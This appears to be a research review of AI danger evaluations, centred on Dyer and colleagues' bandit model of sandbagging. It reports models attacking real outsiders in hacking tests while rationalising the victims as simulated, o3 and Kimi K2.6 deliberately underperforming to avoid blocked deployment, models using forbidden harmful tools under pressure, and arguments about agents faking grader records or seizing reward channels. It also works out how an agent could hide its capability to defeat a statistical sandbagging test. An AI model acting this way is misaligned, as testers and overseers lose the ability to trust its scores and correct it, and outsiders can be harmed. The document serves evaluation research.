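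After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead of answering the question, it kept attacking, including in all 25 replays with the full 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack.

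Anthropic stopped Mythos 5 with a single plain statement that a machine was real, while 16 statements in AISI's summary had no effect. Position may explain some of the difference. Anthropic's statement came immediately before the model's next action, and its scope reminders became much less effective within three turns. In AISI's replays, the statements were inside a long summary written as the model's own notes. The incidents also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

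When asked, the models often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Every invalid argument they saw favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than weaker Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model interprets the evidence in a way that favours the conclusion permitting its next step. They think the motive is probably a drive to complete assigned tasks, but they say that this is difficult to analyse, and they had little information about how the models were trained.

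An agent that simply wanted dangerous outcomes would also have no need to persuade itself that its victim is imaginary, although it might write such things to satisfy a reader. Anthropic checked Mythos 5's internal activity for evidence of this. In the incident involving Mythos 5, the model called the environment simulated at 234 points. At 44 of them, a tool that translates internal activity into text gave readings like "this is real". The tool can make things up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Even if the readings are right, a model can know that its victim is real and still attack only to get the flag.

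In the other half of the study, the researchers examined how widespread the behaviour was. They generated 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table shows their results beside Anthropic's.

| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's simulation | Tried to deliver malicious code in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulation |
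|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 has the worst figure in both columns, but the two figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct, and the directing models ran their scenarios differently. Absolute rates from such simulations evidently depend heavily on the design.

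A score of zero can also have more than one explanation. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but in its written reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also mostly cited practical obstacles in the runs where they stopped short. These three models might well have gone further if the attack had been easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and the two newer OpenAI models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

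The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall in rates reflects better values and how much reflects better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have on a real network.

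Overall, the cyber tests support a loose version of the first prediction. When nothing discouraged a high score, some agents went further to get the flag than anyone had intended. But they seem to have been driven to finish tasks, or to get credit for finishing them. None of these results clearly supports the strict version, in which the agent values the danger itself.

### When a high score costs the model its release

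Testing the second prediction requires a model that knows doing well will count against it. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when prompted, do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. Because the researchers asked for this behaviour, the result shows that the models were capable of it, but not whether they would have a motive to do it unprompted.

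In OpenAI's work on o3, the model was given a set of capability questions and no instruction to pursue any goal. It learned that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The scenario also included a threat that the developer would remove the capabilities being tested. The deployment threshold resembles $h^*$ in the bandit model, with the important difference that the score measured correct answers, and answering correctly harmed no one.

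o3 sandbagged in 1.7% of samples at the end of its capabilities training, before any safety training, and in 10.8% once released. Over the same interval, the share of samples in which it reasoned about graders and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Most other tests, such as the one about falsifying records, didn't show a similar increase. OpenAI concludes that the released model's sandbagging was at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or its capabilities. The behaviour persisted across many variations of the scenario.

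The reversed version told the model that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment, so an agent that wanted release should now try its hardest. Over capabilities training, o3 became more aware of being tested, but only in the version where a high score would block deployment. A general growth in suspicion would have shown up in both versions, so the model seems to have thought more about the test specifically when it could gain from doing badly.

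A rate of 10.8% is still far from the prediction, since an agent that expects a long release should play safe every time. The wish for release could be weak or present only in some runs. A habit of answering correctly could override it, as Hebbar suggests. o3 may also have often disbelieved the threat. Some of the sandbagging may even be a misunderstanding, since models sometimes take a test like this as a hint that the testers want a low score.

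### How much depends on believing the threat

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, October 2026) shows how large an effect disbelief can have. The researchers first looked for open models that would behave well only because they thought they were being observed. They tried 13 and found none. The models either behaved well out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. So the researchers made their own by prompting models to pursue a goal and conceal it.

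The sandbagging experiment tested Kimi K2.6 on ordinary data-analysis questions, with and without a note attached to each question. The note said that the task was a stand-in for dangerous capabilities and that testers would take high performance as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model underperformed on 43% of questions with the note and on none without it.

Haroen and colleagues then trained the model on invented documents that made the note credible, the same technique that Højmark and colleagues used to plant beliefs about graders. Sandbagging rose to 96% of questions when the note was present and stayed at zero when it was absent.

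Their breakdown of the model's reasoning shows where the increase came from. The figures are percentages of all runs with the note.

| | Doubted the note, answered properly | Doubted the note, sandbagged | Accepted the note, answered properly | Accepted the note, sandbagged | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| After training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 95 | 3 |

Before training, the model accepted the note's threat as real in 42% of runs and sandbagged in 40%, so it sandbagged about 95% of the time when it accepted the threat. After training, that rate was about 99%. The training therefore mainly made the model accept the threat more often, and hardly changed what it did once it had accepted it.

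If o3 doubted its scenario as often as Kimi did, its 10.8% sandbagging rate would understate how often it would sandbag when it believed the threat. But disbelief couldn't explain the whole gap, because if o3 sandbagged in about 95% of the samples where it believed the threat, it must have believed it in only about 11% of all samples. Its preference for being released was probably also weaker or less consistent than a goal researchers had written into a prompt.

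Dyer and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rules for certain, so their model leaves out this source of variation. It would be easy to add. If an agent believes with probability $q$ that reaching the threshold will really stop its release, then in the one-round example the dangerous action leads to a shutdown with probability $0.3q$ instead of $0.3$. Its expected reward becomes

$$6.5 + 6.5\,T' - 0.3q\,(10 + 6.5\,T'),$$

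where the 10 is the score that the agent loses if the threat turns out to be real. The safe action is still worth $1 + 6.5\,T'$. The agent therefore sandbags only if $0.3q\,(10 + 6.5\,T')$ is at least 5.5. With ten released rounds, that requires $q$ to be about 0.24 or more. With a thousand, a belief of 0.3% is enough. A calculating agent that expected a long release would thus hold back even if it strongly suspected a bluff. Kimi nearly always answered properly when it doubted the note, so it wasn't weighing the odds in this way. Its own suspicion may have given it a reason to do well, since its prompt had described a developer on the lookout for hidden goals.

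### What sandbagging says about motive

Neither o3 nor Kimi stood to gain anything dangerous. Sandbagging shows that the value of release, $T'\mu_1$, is large enough to affect the agent's behavior, but $\mu_1$ could stand for anything the agent values after release. Even a model that only disliked losing its abilities might sandbag.

The o3 result is therefore equally consistent with an intrinsic incentive and with a trained-in wish to complete many future tasks. It is harder to reconcile with a trained-in habit of doing only the current task, which should have produced correct answers every time. A pure score-seeker shouldn't sandbag to get released either, unless it took the threshold as a clue to what the grader wanted. That remains possible, given the heavy reasoning about graders in this test. Kimi's goal came from its prompt, so its behaviour is evidence of how well a model can carry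 out a plan, but not of which goals training produces.

### Does any agent do both?

The bandit model predicts that a single agent will both try hard and hold back on danger tests. Neither behavior is very distinctive alone, because developers train models to try hard on tests, and any agent with a reason to want release could hold back. An agent that did both on the same danger test, without being instructed to, would be much better evidence for the assumption.

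None of these experiments shows that combination. Mythos 5 pursued its flags relentlessly, but neither AISI nor Anthropic reports telling it that success would prevent its release. The released o3 held back on some questions when success had a downside, but those questions weren't dangerous tasks. The checkpoint that sought the grader's approval in Højmark and colleagues' experiments also came from an earlier stage of training. OpenAI's reversed test comes close to the right design, because only the consequence of a high score changes between the two versions, but its reported results for the reversal concern the model's reasoning about being tested.

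Kimi K2.6 comes closest in behaviour. The same prompted model answered every question properly when nothing was at stake, but underperformed on nearly all of them when a note indicated that a high score would count against it. All the questions were about data analysis, though, so its good answers without the note show that it could answer them but are no evidence that it valued danger.

In AISI's simulation, the newer Claude models attacked outsiders less often when they recognised the test. This is a change in conduct and does not by itself show sandbagging, which means deliberately failing at the permitted task. A model could refrain from attacking outsiders and still capture every flag it was allowed to.

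## What goes wrong when a score stands in for what the agent wants?

No AI system that researchers have tested clearly valued danger for its own sake, so setting an agent's reward equal to its danger score is at best an approximation. An approximation can still be useful if small errors in it hardly change its predictions. The one-round example is small enough that we can check by hand whether that is true here.

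In that example, the safe action always scores 1. The dangerous action scores 5 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, and a score of 10 gets the agent shut down. The agent sandbags once it expects more than about 1.28 rounds of release. The example and the variations below are original calculations, not taken from Dyer and colleagues, and are meant to show how much depends on each part of the assumption.

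### Changing one claim at a time

By playing safe, the agent gives up some reward in the test. Call that amount $g$. In return, it avoids a 30% risk of losing its release. Let $V$ be how much more a released round is worth to the agent than a round spent shut down. The two actions are equally good when $0.3\,V\,T' = g$, so the break-even length of the release is

$$T' = \frac{g}{0.3\,V}.$$

In the original example, $g = 3.5 - 1 = 2.5$ and $V = 6.5$. The cases in the table differ from it in what the agent values or what it loses if shut down, but have the same danger scores and threshold.

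| What changes | $g$ | $V$ | Break-even $T'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1.28 |
| A score of 5 is worth only 2 to the agent | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.30 |
| Every round the agent survives is worth 5 more | 1 | 11.5 | 0.29 |
| Only a tenth of released rounds offer a dangerous task | 2.5 | 0.65 | 12.8 |
| Results in the test are worth nothing | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Only results in the test are worth anything | 2.5 | 0 | never sandbags |
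| The agent dislikes holding back, at a cost of 5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.85 |
| The agent starts with 4 points and loses them on shutdown | 1.3 | 6.5 | 0.67 |
| The agent starts with 4 points and keeps them | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1.28 |
| Shutdown cancels nothing, not even the last score | 5.5 | 6.5 | 2.82 |

An agent can rank outcomes in the same order as the test without valuing them on the test's scale. Suppose a score of 10 is worth 10 to the agent and a score of 1 is worth 1, but a score of 5 could be worth anything in between. The break-even point then lies anywhere from 0 to 2 rounds, depending on what a 5 is worth. An agent that cares little about middling results gives up little by playing safe, because the results it really wants would get it shut down in the test anyway.

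The agent might also care about something besides its score. If it dislikes deceiving its testers as much as it likes a 5-point result, it will sandbag only when the release lasts at least about four rounds. If it dislikes deceiving them twenty times as much, the release must last 53 rounds. Any finite dislike only lengthens the release needed to make sandbagging worthwhile. Sandbagging is ruled out only if the agent would refuse to deceive its testers no matter what it stood to gain.

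Whether the agent sandbags also depends on its patience. Dyer and colleagues' agent values a reward in the thousandth round as much as one in the next round. If it valued each round at 56% or less of the one before, it would never sandbag in this example, even for an endless release. Impatience matters more in a longer test, because the release is further away. At the start of a 50-round test, an agent that valued each round 10% less than the one before would value an endless release at only about a twentieth of one round's reward.

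### Where the zero goes

Suppose the agent values each round it survives 5 points more, both in the test and after release. Playing safe is then worth $6 + 11.5\,T'$ and playing dangerously is worth $0.7 \times (10 + 11.5\,T') = 7 + 8.05\,T'$. The break-even value of $T'$ falls from 1.28 to about 0.29, so a single released round is enough to make the agent sandbag. The only change is how much worse the agent finds being shut down than doing a harmless task.

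In ordinary utility theory, the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to the value of every outcome never changes a choice, because it adds the same amount to each option. This is true here too, provided shutdown counts as an outcome. If the agent also gets 5 points for every round it spends shut down, playing safe is still worth $6 + 11.5\,T'$, playing dangerously is worth $8.5 + 9.55\,T'$, and the break-even $T'$ goes back to 1.28.

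But Dyer and colleagues fix the value of shutdown at zero and take every other value from the test, so the agent must value a round of harmless work exactly as much as not running at all. The testers could not tell from a danger score whether that is right.

The error could go in either direction. If surviving a round is worth at least 8.33 extra points, the agent sandbags even if it will never be released. If every survived round is worth 5 points less, it needs about nine released rounds to make sandbagging worthwhile. At 6.5 points less, a released round is no better than shutdown, and the agent never sandbags. An agent with a strong drive to keep running and one that is indifferent to its own survival could therefore agree about every outcome in the test and still behave in opposite ways.

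Some researchers want to train agents for which this comparison never arises. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose giving agents preferences only between trajectories (courses of events) of the same length. Such an agent could prefer one ten-round run to another but would have no preference between a ten-round run and one that ends after the first round. The aim is to keep advanced agents from resisting shutdown. Such an agent would also have no reason to give up points in a test to get a longer run afterwards.

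### What the agent finds after release

In the model, every released round offers the agent its favourite dangerous action, but a released AI system mostly gets requests for help with emails, code and homework. If only a tenth of released rounds offer a dangerous task, and the agent values nothing else, a released round is worth 0.65 points on average instead of 6.5, and the break-even rises to about 12.8.

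The agent may also value practice and reality differently. Let $w$ be what a result in the test is worth to it, as a fraction of what the same result would be worth in the world, and let $f$ be the share of released rounds that offer a dangerous task. The break-even is then

$$T' \approx 1.28 \times \frac{w}{f}.$$

If the agent cares only about real-world outcomes, $w$ is zero and it sandbags for a release of any length, since it loses nothing by playing safe. The system in Kovařík and colleagues' deployment game behaves this way. With a small $f$, the release must be longer before the agent sandbags, but this may not prevent sandbagging. If one request in a thousand offers a chance to do harm, the break-even point is about 1,280 rounds, which a popular chatbot would complete in well under a minute.

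An agent that also values harmless work gains more from release. If the other nine-tenths of its rounds are worth 5 points each, a released round is worth 5.15 on average, and the break-even drops from 12.8 to 1.6. This agent sandbags almost as readily as Dyer and colleagues' agent, but mainly so that it can do its ordinary work, and its test scores would not reveal that motive.

### Does shutdown undo what an agent has done?

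Under Dyer and colleagues' rule, an agent loses all its points when the testers shut it down. The original example is a weak test of this rule because the agent starts with no points. If it instead started the round with 4 points from earlier tasks, a score of 5 would still leave it below the threshold, and a score of 10 would still get it shut down.

If shutdown cancels the 4 points, playing safe is worth $5 + 6.5\,T'$ and playing dangerously is worth $0.7 \times (9 + 6.5\,T') = 6.3 + 4.55\,T'$, so the break-even $T'$ is about 0.67. If the agent keeps the 4 points whatever happens but gets no credit for the 10-point result that triggered the shutdown, the 4 points count equally for both actions and the break-even stays at 1.28. If it also keeps the 10 points, the break-even rises to 2.82, over four times as long as the 0.67 under the rule Dyer and colleagues use.

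Which version is right depends on what the agent wants. An agent that steals money to spend later loses its gains if it can no longer act, but an agent that wants systems broken into keeps its past successes. The testers may delete the practice servers afterwards, but they would presumably do that whether or not the agent passed. Retraining, which Dyer and colleagues mention as an alternative to shutdown, leaves the agent's past successes in place but puts a successor in charge that has other goals and might try to reverse those successes.

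When the release is long, it makes little difference whether the agent keeps the points it has already earned, because it has far more to lose after release. The rule matters most for an agent on the edge of the threshold that expects no release. If that agent keeps its points, it has no reason to be careful in the last round of the test and will take the most dangerous action.

### When danger scores and dangerous behaviour diverge

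The danger test gives its top score to a complete break-in on a practice server, even though the break-in harms nobody. The score measures skill, but the harm a system does after release also depends on its tendency to use that skill harmfully.

In the bandit model, skill and inclination can't differ in this way. Giving the agent a more dangerous action raises its maximum score and makes it inclined to use that action whenever it safely can. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for real models by giving twelve of them the same simulated powers and seeing which ones used them.

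Each scenario gives the model a job and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the harm it would do. That tool needs no input, so using it takes no skill. The permitted tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the fault is in the underlying system and not in how the model used the tool. The model then receives up to twelve increasingly insistent messages about, for example, a deadline, money or a plan to replace it. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources), and each is run with six kinds of pressure. The score is the percentage of runs in which the model ever uses the forbidden tool.

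| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The models had identical tools, but their use of the forbidden one under pressure ranged from 10.5% to 79.0%, so a model's abilities evidently don't determine what it will do. The models didn't misunderstand the rules either, since they answered no in more than 99% of cases when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool.

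Sehwag and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.10 between each model's score and its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A caption links higher ratings to more misuse, but the main text links them to more safety. With twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so this result can't establish that ability and inclination are unrelated. LMArena also measures general quality, not dangerous skill. The spread in scores among models with the same tools is much better evidence.

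Some of the increase in the table may come from models having more chances to give in, rather than from pressure. A run without pressure lasts at most 12 turns, while a full run can last 156, with the permitted tool failing every time. But some models usually gave in right after a new message arrived, in more than 90% of cases for GPT-4o, so the messages must account for a good part of the increase.

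An agent that valued danger would have used the forbidden tool at once, without pressure. Most of these models tried the permitted tool first and turned to the forbidden one when the task seemed impossible without it. Their most common explanation was that they needed to finish the task. This fits a trained-in incentive to complete tasks much better than a desire to cause harm, although Sehwag and colleagues built the motive to finish into their scenarios by making the harmful tool the only one that worked.

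### Goodhart's law

Even a score that tracks danger well may stop doing so once an agent starts to pursue it. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose an agent has ten hours for a hacking test. An hour of real hacking produces one break-in, worth 10 points. An hour of fooling the grader produces no break-ins but earns 30 points. Training starts with an agent that does nothing and keeps adjusting its behaviour in whatever direction raises the score fastest. Fooling the grader earns three times as many points per hour, so each adjustment adds three minutes of it for every minute of hacking. When the agent is using all ten hours, it spends 2.5 on hacking and 7.5 on fooling the grader. By then the score has risen from 0 to 250, and real break-ins from 0 to 2.5.

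From that point, the agent can raise its score only by hacking less and deceiving more. The score climbs from 250 to 300 while the number of break-ins falls back to zero. A tester who looked only at the score would see steady progress throughout.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies training on a proxy, an imperfect version of the true reward function. It finds that, with high probability across a wide range of environments, optimising the proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. The paper also derives two training methods that provably avoid the decline.

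The model uses one number as both the agent's goal and the testers' evidence, and these two uses can conflict. An agent that pursued its danger score would collect points wherever they were easiest to get, and the score would become a worse guide to how dangerous the agent was. Sandbagging also makes the score less reliable, because it lowers the score while the agent's abilities stay the same.

A weak agent that fakes its danger scores might be only a nuisance, since faking a break-in is better than committing one, but a very capable agent might do serious damage to protect its supply of points. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flawed objective, have been benign, and that developers can usually fix the objective afterwards. But they establish conditions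 under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes, as the modelled agent does, tends to end in catastrophe.

### Two goals that fit the same rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent might come to pursue the number itself. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience what it is rewarded for.

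Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. According to one, reward depends on the number that the box displays, and so on the state of the world. According to the other, reward depends on the number that reaches the camera. As long as nobody interferes with the camera, both hypotheses predict exactly the same rewards. If $D$ is the agent's experience so far, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{camera} \mid D)}{P(\text{world} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{world})},$$

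because each hypothesis gives $D$ the same probability. However much ordinary experience the agent gathers, it ends up with the same odds it started with.

The agent can test whether its reward depends on the camera's reading, for example by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that it does. From then on, its best plan is to control the camera and stop anyone from taking it away. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do this, with catastrophic results.

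The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, rationally weighs the benefits and downsides of learning, and doesn't start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis. It also assumes that the experiment has only small downsides for the agent, that seizing control is possible, and that the agent can outwit the people who try to stop it.

The same ambiguity arises in a hacking test, where every reward the agent gets fits both "I broke in" and "the grader recorded a break-in". Suppose that real hacking earns 6.5 points a round on average, and that the agent could alter the record to show 10 points every time. Leaving shutdown aside, the agent loses 6.5 points by trying this once if altered records don't count, and gains 3.5 points in every round if they do. With a thousand rounds to go, the experiment is worthwhile if the agent thinks it has at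 least a 0.2% chance of working.

Turner's objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* applies here too, because an agent need not treat reward as evidence about what it should want. An agent could understand that covering the camera would bring reward and still not want to do it, just as someone can believe that heroin would feel wonderful and never want to try it.

This objection is weaker for an agent that has to learn what success means as it goes. A system that faces one unfamiliar video game after another can do well only by noticing what raises the score and doing more of it. Such a system has to form theories about where its rewards come from, and it may come to apply the same method everywhere.

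Training an agent in a narrow environment could also block the argument. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would find "I get reward for winning" a far simpler theory than one involving computers and memory chips. Training an agent to care only about the next few moments would help too, because it would then have to give up a large share of everything it cares about to run the experiment.

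The argument mostly doesn't apply to today's danger tests, because a language model under test usually receives no reward while it works and learns nothing permanent from the result. It therefore can't experiment to find out which hypothesis about its reward is right. In training, a model does receive rewards and learn from them. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on danger scores, the rewards were consistent with both hypotheses, so if the model came to want something, it could have been either the break-ins or the record of them.

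### Workers who are paid by the score

When a factory pays workers for each item they make, reward equals score, with the score being the number of items made. If management sees high output, it concludes that the job is easy and cuts the rate or raises the quota. Workers who foresee this produce less than they could, and economists call the result the ratchet effect.

The ratchet effect is hard to observe in a real workplace, since nobody knows how much the workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, got around this by hiring people to stuff envelopes for a university's alumni association. Everyone worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first. For 42 people, the rate stayed the same in the second period regardless of their output, so their output shows how much such workers could produce. Another 45 knew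 that if they finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period, their rate would drop to 10 cents in the second.

The limit of 29 envelopes is like the safety threshold $h^*$, and the second period is like the release. A typical worker could finish about 35 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the second. Finishing all 35 in the first period would earn the worker \$7.00 and then \$4.50, or \$11.50 in total. Stopping at 29 would earn \$5.80 and then \$9.00, or \$14.80. Cardella and Depew calculate that even someone as fast as the fastest workers would earn more by stopping at 29.

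| | No limit | Limit of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Average envelopes in the first period | 34.6 | 29.4 |
| Workers who finished 29 or fewer | 24% | 71% |
| Workers who finished exactly 28 or 29 | 2% | 36% |

Many, but not all, of the workers did what the theory predicts. About 76% of those without a limit finished more than 29 envelopes, compared with 29% of those with one. If the two groups were equally able, roughly six in ten of the people who stood to gain by holding back did so. The rest kept working and lost money. Fatigue can't explain the difference between the groups, because both did the same work at the same initial rate.

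Cardella and Depew also judged workers in groups of seven, cutting everyone's pay rate if four or more went over the limit. Average output was then 33.5, not significantly below the level without a limit, since each worker could hope that others would hold back. When the groups could talk for three minutes beforehand, 53% of workers stayed at or under 29. Copies of one AI model might hold back together without talking, because they would probably reason alike and have the same goals.

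A field experiment in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) bears on the prediction about $T'$. A manager offered tree planters, who didn't know they were being studied, 16 cents per tree and promised to raise the rate if they planted less in the first few days than on an earlier, similar piece of land. Output fell by about 15% on a small block, where the planters expected to work for five days, and by much more on a large block, where they expected to work for ten (the paper gives both 30% and 39.6%). The planters with longer to benefit from the higher rate held back more, as the model predicts, but the comparison isn't perfect because the blocks had different crews and weather, which the researchers tried to correct for.

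The model's agent does as much as it can in every round after release, but the planters planted fewer trees after their raise. They averaged 1,649 trees a day on the large block at the new rate of 20 cents, compared with 1,821 a day on the earlier land at 16 cents. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may not have wanted to reveal that they had been holding back. The planters still had a manager, while nobody watches the released agent in the model. Developers do monitor many released AI systems, so a system that had sandbagged might have a similar reason to stay cautious.

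### Is the right direction enough?

Dyer and colleagues defend their model as a possible source of "precise predictions" because a capable AI system might reason in the model's terms. The variations on the one-round example make this hard to accept, since small, reasonable changes to what the agent wants move the break-even point from zero rounds to more than twelve, or remove it altogether. Even a system that solved its own problem perfectly would reach a different answer from the model's if its problem contained different numbers.

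A more modest defence is that a simple model only needs to get the direction of an effect right. Economists expect a model of piece rates to predict that a limit will lower output, not that a worker will stop at 28 envelopes. Several of Dyer and colleagues' predictions meet this standard.

Most clearly, a longer release makes sandbagging more attractive. In the example, playing safe beats playing dangerously by $0.3\,V\,T' - g$. This grows with $T'$ whenever $V$ is positive, that is, when the agent would rather be released than shut down, for whatever reason. The scale of its rewards, where zero is set and what happens to its past points affect only how long the release must be before playing safe is the better choice. The tree planters behaved this way, although none of the AI experiments described so far varied the length of the release.

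The prediction that a system will score lower when a high score would block its release also requires only that $V$ is positive and that the system believes the threat. Both o3 and Kimi K2.6 shifted toward lower scores, though o3 did this much less often.

Other predictions depend on a positive $g$ as well, because they require the agent to gain something from the test itself. These include the burst of dangerous actions at the start of a lenient test and the return to dangerous actions near the end. An agent that cares only about the real world would show neither, and a tester who waited for the burst would wrongly conclude that the agent was hiding nothing. A statistical test built on the agent's exact policy requires even stronger assumptions, since it relies on the numbers as well as the direction.

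The prediction of greater danger after release is only partly right. The agent that wants to complete as many tasks as it can could average almost 20 danger points per round and still pass the lenient test. After release, if one request in a hundred were dangerous and the agent acted as it did in the 50-round simulation, it would average about 0.8 points per request, less than under test. But on the dangerous requests themselves it would average 78.4 points, about four times its average in the test.

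## Can an evaluator tell from the scores what the agent wants?

When a model gets a low danger score, testers can't be sure whether it was unable to do the tasks or chose not to. Some ways of finding out require the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2024, Tice and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights of a model that is deliberately underperforming can raise its score. Outside testers often have no access to the weights, so Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test that uses only the list of scores.

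### Sandbagger or incompetent?

The test's null hypothesis is that the agent follows the optimal policy of the bandit model, acting dangerously when the consequences are acceptable to it and safely otherwise. The alternative, which represents honest incompetence, is that the agent always plays $a_5$, the weakest of the five simulated actions, which scores 0 in 95% of rounds.

Each explanation assigns a probability to any list of scores $r_1, \dots, r_\tau$, where $\tau$ is the round in which the run ends:

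$$f_0 = \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_{\pi^*(h_{t-1})}(r_t), \qquad f_1 = \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_{a_5}(r_t).$$

Here $\pi^*(h_{t-1})$ is the action the optimal sandbagger takes in round $t$ when its running total is $h_{t-1}$. The testers compute the likelihood ratio $f_1/f_0$. If it exceeds a cut-off $b$, they reject the null hypothesis and clear the agent of sandbagging. A higher cut-off clears fewer sandbaggers but leaves more incompetent agents under suspicion.

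The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test on the same scores can clear more of the incompetent agents while wrongly clearing the same share of sandbaggers. But this holds only for the choice between these two exact policies.

In a made-up example, a test has four rounds and a threshold of 200, and is followed by a million rounds of release. Because the sandbagger would lose those million rounds if it were shut down, it plays $a_5$ until no possible scores in the remaining test rounds could get it shut down, then switches to its most dangerous action, $a_1$. Suppose the scores are 0, 20, 0 and 90.

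| Round | Total before | Sandbagger's action | Score | Probability if sandbagging | Probability if incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $a_5$ | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | $a_5$ | 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 20 | $a_5$ | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 20 | $a_1$ | 90 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Multiplying down the columns gives $f_0 \approx 0.0068$ and $f_1 \approx 0.00009$. The ratio $f_1/f_0$ is 1/75, so the sandbagger is 75 times as likely to produce these scores. If the last score had been 0, the ratio would have been 0.95/0.01 = 95 in favour of incompetence. The first three rounds don't affect the ratio, because both agents would have played $a_5$.

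### How well the test did in simulation

Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs under each hypothesis, with $T = 50$ rounds and thresholds of 500, 200 and 100. At a threshold of 500, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly, even when the release period was $10^{200}$ rounds. At the two lower thresholds, it separated them less well as the release period grew.

They explain the result at 500 by saying that even such a long release gives the agent no incentive to take significant steps to feign pure incompetence. The action probabilities suggest otherwise. The agent would play $a_5$ for most of the test because the possible release is so long. It gives itself away in the last few rounds, when it can no longer reach 500 and switches to $a_1$.

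The threshold affects how often a very cautious agent gets such an opportunity. The shares in this table are this report's own calculations from the paper's probabilities.

| Threshold | Highest total at which $a_1$ is safe in the last round | Runs in which the agent is at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | about 99% |
| 200 | 100 | about 51% |
| 100 | 0 | about 8% |

The paper's text contradicts itself about the test with a threshold of 100 and 100 released rounds, describing it first as performing "reasonably well" and then as "almost useless". Working backwards through the model supports the second description. The optimal sandbagger plays $a_5$ in every round, except that it plays $a_1$ in the last round if its total is still 0. In the 92% of runs where the total is no longer 0 by then, it behaves exactly like the incompetent agent. No cut-off can therefore clear incompetent agents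 at a rate eight or more percentage points higher than sandbaggers.

The optimal policy is the same with only ten released rounds, so the test should be just as weak there. However, the text describes the test as working reasonably well in that case too.

Even at 500, the statistical test works only if the agent doesn't expect it. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced agent might foresee the test and sandbag in a more sophisticated way. If the agent plays $a_5$ throughout, it has the best possible chance of release and gives up at most 490 test points, while a release of 1,000 rounds is worth 78,400. So it should hide its ability until the end if it thinks there is even a 1% chance that the statistical test would otherwise prevent its release.

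Dyer and colleagues also leave open how the test's reliability depends in general on the threshold and the two periods. For more complicated agents, testers might have to estimate the two probabilities by simulation instead of calculating them.

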